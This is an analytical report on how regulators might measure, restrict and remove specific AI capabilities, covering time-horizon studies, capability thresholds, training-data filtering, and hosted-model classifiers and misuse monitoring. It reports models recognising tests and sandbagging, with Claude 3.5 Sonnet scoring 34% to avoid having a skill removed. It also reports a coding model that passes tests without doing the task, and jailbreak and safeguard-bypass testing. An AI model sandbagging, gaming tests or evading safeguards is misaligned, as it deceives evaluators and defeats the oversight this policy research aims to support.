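METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Using these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because a computer can check whether a program runs, while a person has to judge whether a research idea is good. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical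 arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at the research group Epoch AI. Both models top Epoch's general index of AI capability, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real work from the organisation. High scores on checkable tasks can overstate what a model can do on other work, just as poor elicitation can understate it.

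Outside researchers have questioned what a time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

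Regulators can use these measurements to track how fast models are improving, but they are a poor basis for a fixed limit. If the law required special approval above a 24-hour horizon, a model measured at 24 hours could, given an error of that size, have a true horizon of about 10 hours or about 55.

When tests can't settle whether a model has a capability, testers have to use judgement. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said this conclusion was uncertain. METR based its observations on access to the model, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Such an expert opinion is useful, but a company that lost its licence because of one would have good grounds to challenge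 it, as would members of the public if the opinion favoured the company.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

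A model that recognises a test may underperform on it, but won't necessarily do so. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and documents stating that a model scoring above 50% would have its arithmetic ability removed. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well. The researchers deliberately created a strong incentive to fail, and the model is now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary testing.

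For a regulator, though, even the possibility that a model is holding back weakens the statistics. If it does so because it has recognised the test, all its failures have the same cause, so 2,900 of them are little better evidence of inability than one. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, examine the model's written reasoning, or train the model on the task to see whether its score jumps. Most of this requires more access than an ordinary customer has, and a licensing law would have to guarantee that access.

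### How developers use thresholds

The largest AI companies already make decisions based on single capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

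In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It delayed the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that the classification required OpenAI to add safeguards before release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had found two unknown vulnerabilities by itself and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. OpenAI said it also monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Concern about this one capability delayed the entire model, including unrelated functions such as translation.

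In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. A year later it decided that the cyber and biology skills of its Mythos-class models had passed a threshold of significant risk. It then released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards, and to selected users as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

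The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" in fields such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels, while there is still time to prepare safeguards.

The "cannot rule out" standard is sensible because negative test results are weak evidence of safety. A developer that waited for proof of danger would take every negative result as good news, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic acted while the evidence was still uncertain. A regulator could adopt the same rule, but it would sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be harmless. It would also have to set the thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them, which each company now does for itself.

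These thresholds lead to two kinds of safeguard. Some apply only to the dangerous capability, such as refusing to help with an attack. Others have to cover the whole model, such as protecting the weights from theft, because a thief who steals them gets every capability.

### Could a regulator write a definition as precise as a driving feature's?

Two engineers who check the minimum and maximum speed of a driving feature on the same car should get nearly the same answer. But OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel", each of which experts could reasonably disagree about. Zero Energy had strong security controls but no active defenders, so it is debatable whether it counts as a hardened target. AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating, but someone who looked only at Irregular's elite challenges might have doubted it.

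A regulator could define a capability by a test. For example, it could restrict any model that compromises a specified test network without human help in at least one of ten runs, with safeguards off and a budget of $500 per run. This rule would be precise, but the test might not measure the capability reliably. A model might fail on that network and succeed on a slightly different one, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the official test. The regulator would have to keep the test network secret and replace it often, which would make it harder for companies to know in advance what the law required.

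Test-based definitions are more useful for restricting a capability than for certifying its absence. If a model breaks into the test network, the regulator has good reason to act, whatever the model might do on other networks. A model that fails should get at most a temporary clearance, which lists the elicitation methods the testers used and expires when someone finds a better one.

Permitted capabilities are easier to assess. An error rate measured on a large sample could be enough to approve a model for summarising patient notes. The regulator would still know very little about the thousands of other things the model can do, and a list of permitted capabilities would forbid all of them without anyone having measured them.

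## Can a capability be removed from a model for good?

When tests show that a model has a forbidden capability, its developer can try to remove it from the weights before release. This matters most for open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's filters. Since 2025 researchers have found ways to make removal last much longer, but no experiment has shown that it is permanent. The methods work better on factual knowledge than on skills such as finding vulnerabilities.

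### Refusal training and unlearning

The usual safeguard is refusal training. After pretraining, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, such as those for instructions to make a nerve agent. The model learns when to decline, but its knowledge of chemistry stays in its weights. Fine-tuning can restore abilities that refusal training and similar methods have only suppressed.

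Unlearning is an attempt to erase the knowledge itself. The developer trains the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while staying good at everything else. One well-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal signals on that subject towards a random pattern and keeps its signals on other subjects steady. A model treated this way can seem to lack the knowledge when tested, but the effect is easily reversed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a very small amount of further training restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pretraining.

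### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead stop the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They compiled a list of terms from papers on dual-use biology and dropped every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier during the last phase of training to recheck the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

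The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions chosen as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Next they trained the models on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after training. Training on unrelated text quickly weakened those other safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Businesses often customise open models, so they could undo a weaker safeguard by accident.

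A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A search tool could therefore supply the information that filtering removed, although a person with that tool could also read the passage directly. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using such passages. No combination of defences withstood attacks that both trained the model further and supplied the information.

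A company that hosts its model could turn this weakness into an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could offer everyone the same filtered model and connect a database of sensitive research only for trusted users.

Anthropic has also tried filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. Its score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on other tests. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that know far more. The researchers also did not test whether further training would restore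 the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford got much stronger results by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. A long, harmless document may contain one dangerous sentence, and a document filter has to keep or remove the whole document. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

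### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model further as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best methods. The resulting model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

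Even so, it did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports both findings.

Neither finding shows that OpenAI had removed a capability. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This is a rough comparison between two different models, but the result isn't surprising, because a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents.

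In the cyber tests, the modified model failed on every simulated network unless it was given hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of its failures to general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on promising ideas. The Zero Energy results show that models have improved quickly in these areas. If an open model is safe only because it is generally weak, the argument for releasing it will not apply to its successor.

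The comparison with other open models has a similar flaw. If each release is acceptable as long as it is about as dangerous as the last, small increases can add up to a very dangerous model without any single release looking decisive. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, which are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter that flagged fewer documents would keep more useful biology but let more dangerous text through.

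Localisation is a way to tolerate such mistakes. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach and applied it to virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights.

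The method tolerates mislabelled text because, once the reserved part has specialised in virology, it also picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Researchers call this effect absorption. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general ability, their model lost more biology than models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 6% more computing to reach that ability.

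*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once by giving a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be turned on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model, while filtering would require training a new model for each version. In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject. When half the labels were missing, deletion worked better. It left the model as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a filtered model.

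This method is the closest research has come to a technical basis for approving individual capabilities. A regulator could approve the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and require the developer to delete it from the public version, or from weights that anyone can download. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

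### How much further training a removal can withstand

Two studies from late 2026 measured durability directly. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. It trained a model on filtered text and interrupted the training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting the medical documents that had been removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then measured how hard it was to restore what the models had lost.

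| Experiment | Method and largest model | Resistance to further training | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering, 6.9 billion weights | Up to 305 million tokens | None observed |
| Rathi and Radford | Token filtering, 1.8 billion | About 10 times that of unlearning | None noticeable |
| Shilov and colleagues | Localisation, 254 million | 92 million tokens, against 13 million for RMU | 6% slower training |
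| Roland and colleagues | Removable modules, 5 billion | Similar to filtering, in a test with about 0.5 million tokens | Small |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering and suppression, 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens, against 0.1 million for filtering alone | Small in general, larger in biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering of viral proteins, 3 billion | Under $80 of computing | Almost none |

The token counts in different rows aren't comparable, because each team chose its own test of when the knowledge had returned. Comparisons within a row are more informative. Glarou and Jaggi made relearning take 20 times as much text, but that was still only about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. Shilov and colleagues found that strict filtering lasted as long as localisation, so localisation's advantage is that it handles bad labels better.

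All these costs are low in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing even the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable text to train on. Getting that text may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and that real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public. How long filtering lasts therefore depends heavily on who can get the missing data, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive of it.

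In both of the late 2026 studies, restoring a removed capability took more training in larger models. If the trend continues, recovery could be much harder in frontier models, but the largest models tested had only a few billion weights.

A regulator could still use such results if it didn't require the removal to be permanent. It could adopt the kind of limit that *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* proposes and give a skilled team, say, $1 million to try to restore the forbidden capability. If the team fails, the model's pass should count only for a limited time, as with other negative results, especially as computing gets cheaper.

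### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for this because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a model has nowhere else to learn them if the developer removes those documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

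A skill such as finding vulnerabilities doesn't come from a small set of documents, because a model can build it up from ordinary code, bug reports and programming lessons. It is also equally useful to attackers and defenders. Suppose a shop's website lets any customer open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. A security engineer who wants to fix this flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it must both notice it first. The engineer may even carry out the attack to prove that the flaw is real. A model that could no longer notice such flaws would also write websites that contain them.

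The same overlap exists inside the network. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so training a model to fail at one tends to damage its performance on the other. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a set of tests for unlearning, therefore changes the goal from deleting a concept to preventing its harmful applications while preserving its useful ones. This is sensible for a hosted model, but it leaves the skill in the weights and requires the model to infer the user's purpose. On an open-weight model, it would share the main weakness of refusal training.

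Some results look more hopeful. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers greatly reduced a model's score on questions about offensive cybersecurity with little effect on its general computing knowledge. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model could fail them and still find a flaw in a program it is reading. The tests of Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module have a similar limitation. The team trained the module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems.

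Localisation has also worked on a behaviour in a much larger model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a coding model with 32 billion weights that sometimes cheated by passing a task's test without doing the task. When researchers explicitly told the model to cheat, the untreated version did so about 30% of the time and the treated version never did. The treatment removed a tendency to cheat, but the model may still have had the programming skill that cheating requires.

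*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Roland and colleagues accept that cleanly separating two capabilities may be impossible by any method if they overlap enough. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask a developer to remove detailed knowledge of pathogens, but no developer could currently meet a request for a model that can repair software without being able to find its flaws.

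### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Customers can also fine-tune some hosted models. They upload examples, and the company trains a customised version on its own computers and keeps the weights. It can inspect the examples, test the result, run its usual classifiers around the new version, and shut it down if something goes wrong. Even a shallow safeguard is more useful here, because the customer can't access the weights. O'Brien and colleagues think that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only where users must go through an interface the developer monitors.

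Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found in *Follow the Gradient* that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety even when no single example looks harmful. They built a tool that estimates which examples push a model towards unsafe answers, and used it to remove the worst 20% of a public training set. The success rate of one automated jailbreak fell by up to 22% in models trained on the rest, and the models' other abilities stayed much the same. A company that screens only for offensive or dangerous text would miss many of these examples, so it should also test each customised model. A regulator could make this testing a condition of offering the service.

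With open weights, the developer never sees the examples and often doesn't know that anyone has modified the model. The law can hold some of the people who modify a model responsible for it, as the EU AI Act does, but they are hard to trace. Almost all enforcement therefore has to happen before release, through a worst-case test like OpenAI's in which the regulator or an independent team plays the attacker.

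### The dispute over router firmware

American regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves Wi-Fi routers for particular radio frequencies and power levels, but software controls those settings, and owners can replace the software. Some routers had interfered with weather radar at airports. In 2014 the FCC adopted rules for one Wi-Fi band that required manufacturers to stop outsiders from reprogramming the radio to work outside its approved limits.

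In guidance issued in 2015, the FCC went further and asked manufacturers how they prevented owners from installing open-source firmware such as DD-WRT. Firmware is the basic software that runs a device. Programmers and security researchers objected that the cheapest way to comply was to lock the whole router, which would also stop owners from fixing security flaws that the manufacturer had ignored. In November 2015 the FCC said it had not meant to ban open firmware and rewrote the guidance.

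The manufacturer TP-Link locked its American routers anyway. In an August 2016 settlement, it agreed to pay $200,000 because some of its routers had let users exceed the power limits, and it promised to work on supporting open firmware again. Linksys had meanwhile found a better solution for some of its models, storing the radio limits separately from the rest of the software so that owners could change nearly everything else.

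That solution depended on engineers being able to put the restricted function where the owner couldn't reach it. A removable module comes close to this in a hosted model, because the company decides whether to switch it on. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the module before release but can't stop the new owner from training the missing knowledge back in.

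## Can a company close off one capability of a model it hosts?

A company that hosts its model can leave a dangerous capability in the weights, control who uses it, and tighten or loosen those controls later. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it launched one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to anyone and had safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but no cyber safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Anthropic says the two performed effectively the same in sessions where no safeguard was triggered.

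This comes close to capability-specific approval, except that the company itself decides what to permit.

### How the classifiers work

When a safety classifier detects a request in a restricted area, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the system tells the user about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Unlike a refusal, it still gives a student with an innocent question about viruses a good answer.

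The cyber classifiers cover attacks broadly, from exploiting a vulnerability to moving through a victim's network. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions in biology and chemistry, but with Fable 5 it blocked most requests in both fields. Models had become better at practical scientific work, such as predicting how a virus's shell assembles, and Anthropic feared that well-resourced groups would use Fable 5 for dangerous research. The classifiers also targeted distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way, and whoever makes a copy can release it without safeguards.

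Anthropic was less open about a fourth area, the development of frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a plan to alter some queries in this area and steer the model away from helping, without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after a strong negative reaction. A changelog entry dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the two models, mentions the earlier version of this safeguard.

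Hidden restrictions would cause problems for regulators as well as customers. Users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, and an outside tester might conclude that the model lacks an ability the company has only suppressed. Mowshowitz also suspects that this restriction is partly about competition. A regulator would need to ask whether a company is closing off a capability because it is dangerous or because rivals would find it useful.

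Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps the basic arrangement with some changes since June, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Biology and chemistry requests now fall back to the newer Opus 5, while requests about attack techniques still go to Opus 4.8. A narrow set of tasks in frontier model development also falls back, and this is visible to the user. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model.

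Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. It does this in biology, distillation and model development, where it says false alarms are rarest. It doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests, which suggests that its classifiers still make more mistakes there.

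### Where Anthropic draws the line

Biology and chemistry began with an almost complete block, but Anthropic wanted programmers to be able to use Fable 5 for ordinary security work. After the model returned to service in July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber tasks into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all requests |
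| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

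Security testers and criminals both write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a classifier usually can't determine either.

The rule on finding vulnerabilities was more complicated. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but to let it find easier ones. The flaw that lets a shop's customers open each other's invoices would probably be permitted. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, so the request alone may not show whether it should be blocked. The range of permitted flaws also grows whenever a competitor releases a better model.

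Anthropic handles uncertain cases by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a user who slips past the classifier will often reach only borderline material that is still harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

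### What the tests found

In Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, so this result shows only that they recognise undisguised attacks.

Other testers did try to evade the safeguards. Anthropic was most concerned about a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, because a narrower one gives an attacker much less. Participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Outside testing firms also failed to find one that worked on long tasks. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

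Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet completed one.

A thousand hours without success is good evidence but leaves considerable room for doubt. If successes came at a constant rate, the result would be compatible with one about every 330 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. That calculation treats all testers as equally skilled, and AISI's partial success suggests they aren't. A government that wanted to misuse the model could employ people as skilled as AISI's for much longer than a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

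Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a smaller gap, a way past the cyber safeguards, which led the US government to impose export controls on both models. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because it reached only into the safety margin. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

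By September Anthropic was describing its results differently. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that testing, including work by two outside organisations, had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Critical is the highest of five levels on a scale that Anthropic had drafted in the meantime, so the statement does not rule out that someone had found a jailbreak one level down.

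### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone using the model to write marketing copy might never have seen a fallback, while a virologist would have seen one in most sessions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Anthropic was promoting the model's scientific ability at the time, yet its *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company blocked life-science research tasks in its most capable model.

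The company started with such a broad block partly because requests from legitimate research can look much like requests from someone developing a weapon. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

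In August Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier with new examples produced from the rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a blood test or explain a symptom. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so the model remains unsuitable for professional drug research.

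The announcement is less exact about whether the narrower classifier misses dangerous requests more often, saying only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A regulator would want to know what share of dangerous requests it misses, because a classifier can easily raise fewer false alarms by flagging fewer requests overall.

Anthropic says that users of its programming tool can expect the cyber safeguards to intervene around 60% less often per session in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't mean that the classifier has become 60% more accurate. The model still isn't allowed to write exploits for those vulnerabilities, carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins) or search compiled programs for flaws. A regulator that approved capabilities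 separately would also have to decide whether a company needs its consent for a rule change like this one. RDW had to approve even Tesla's reduction of its speed margin.

A coding benchmark gives some idea of how much the restrictions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8%. Since the two are the same model, the safeguards probably account for much of the gap, although chance may play a part. Fable 5.1 still did better than Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. Closing off part of the model's cyber ability therefore seems to have removed more than half of its lead over Opus 5 on this benchmark, though withholding the model would have denied users the whole lead.

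### A hypothetical example of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model handles one million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the others would flag 990 harmful sessions and 39,960 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
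| Harmful sessions | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless sessions | 39,960 | 959,040 | 999,000 |
| Total | 40,950 | 959,050 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 40,950 flags are correct, or about 2.4%. For every harmful session it catches, the classifier interrupts about 40 harmless ones.

A company that closed an account after each flag would punish dozens of innocent customers for every guilty one. Staff would need about 3,400 hours to review every flag at five minutes each. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes much more sense at these error rates, because it does little harm to customers the classifier wrongly flags.

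If a better classifier cut false alarms by 85%, to 0.6% of harmless sessions, and still caught 99% of harmful ones, about 14% of flags would be correct. But if only 100 of the million sessions were harmful, about one in 400 of the original classifier's flags would be correct. No company knows exactly how many of its sessions are harmful, so none can calculate exactly what share of its own flags are correct. Anthropic's figure of under 5% includes requests that the company intended to catch, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

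The ten missed sessions also matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. But those attempts would also set off about 99 flags. A company that tracks accounts, rather than looking at each request by itself, could notice this pattern and stop the attacker early.

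### Watching for misuse across many requests

Looking for such patterns requires records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, then delete it in almost all cases. This included traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. It intended the records to help with new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

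Business customers objected to some of the terms, and by September Anthropic had a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This protects trade secrets better, but it relies on a company to investigate its own employees. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers may use the models with no data retention, so Anthropic has given up part of the record it required from everyone in June.

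Anthropic also uses the model itself to look for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each answer, to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude reports what kind of harm might be involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the case. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

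On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count misuse that both systems missed. The same model that helped a malicious user might also fail to recognize the misuse afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Because the assessment follows the answer, it can't prevent the first harmful reply, but it can help the company stop a campaign of misuse.

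In late 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying operation in which suspected state-backed attackers used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026). Both reports cover only misuse that Anthropic detected.

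Some harmful projects consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. Reading whole conversations and comparing an account's activity over several weeks can help a company detect such projects. But a group may spread its work across several accounts or several companies' models, so that no company sees enough to be suspicious. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns. A regulator could require the same of every developer and compare the reports, although this would give officials sensitive information about what people ask AI models.

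### Trusted access and identity

Blocking a capability for everyone also denies it to the people who could do the most good with it. To avoid this, Anthropic lifts individual restrictions for vetted users. At launch, members of Project Glasswing, its partnership with organisations that defend important software, got the model without cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. A company can therefore give a hospital laboratory, a security firm and the public different permissions while serving them all from one set of weights.

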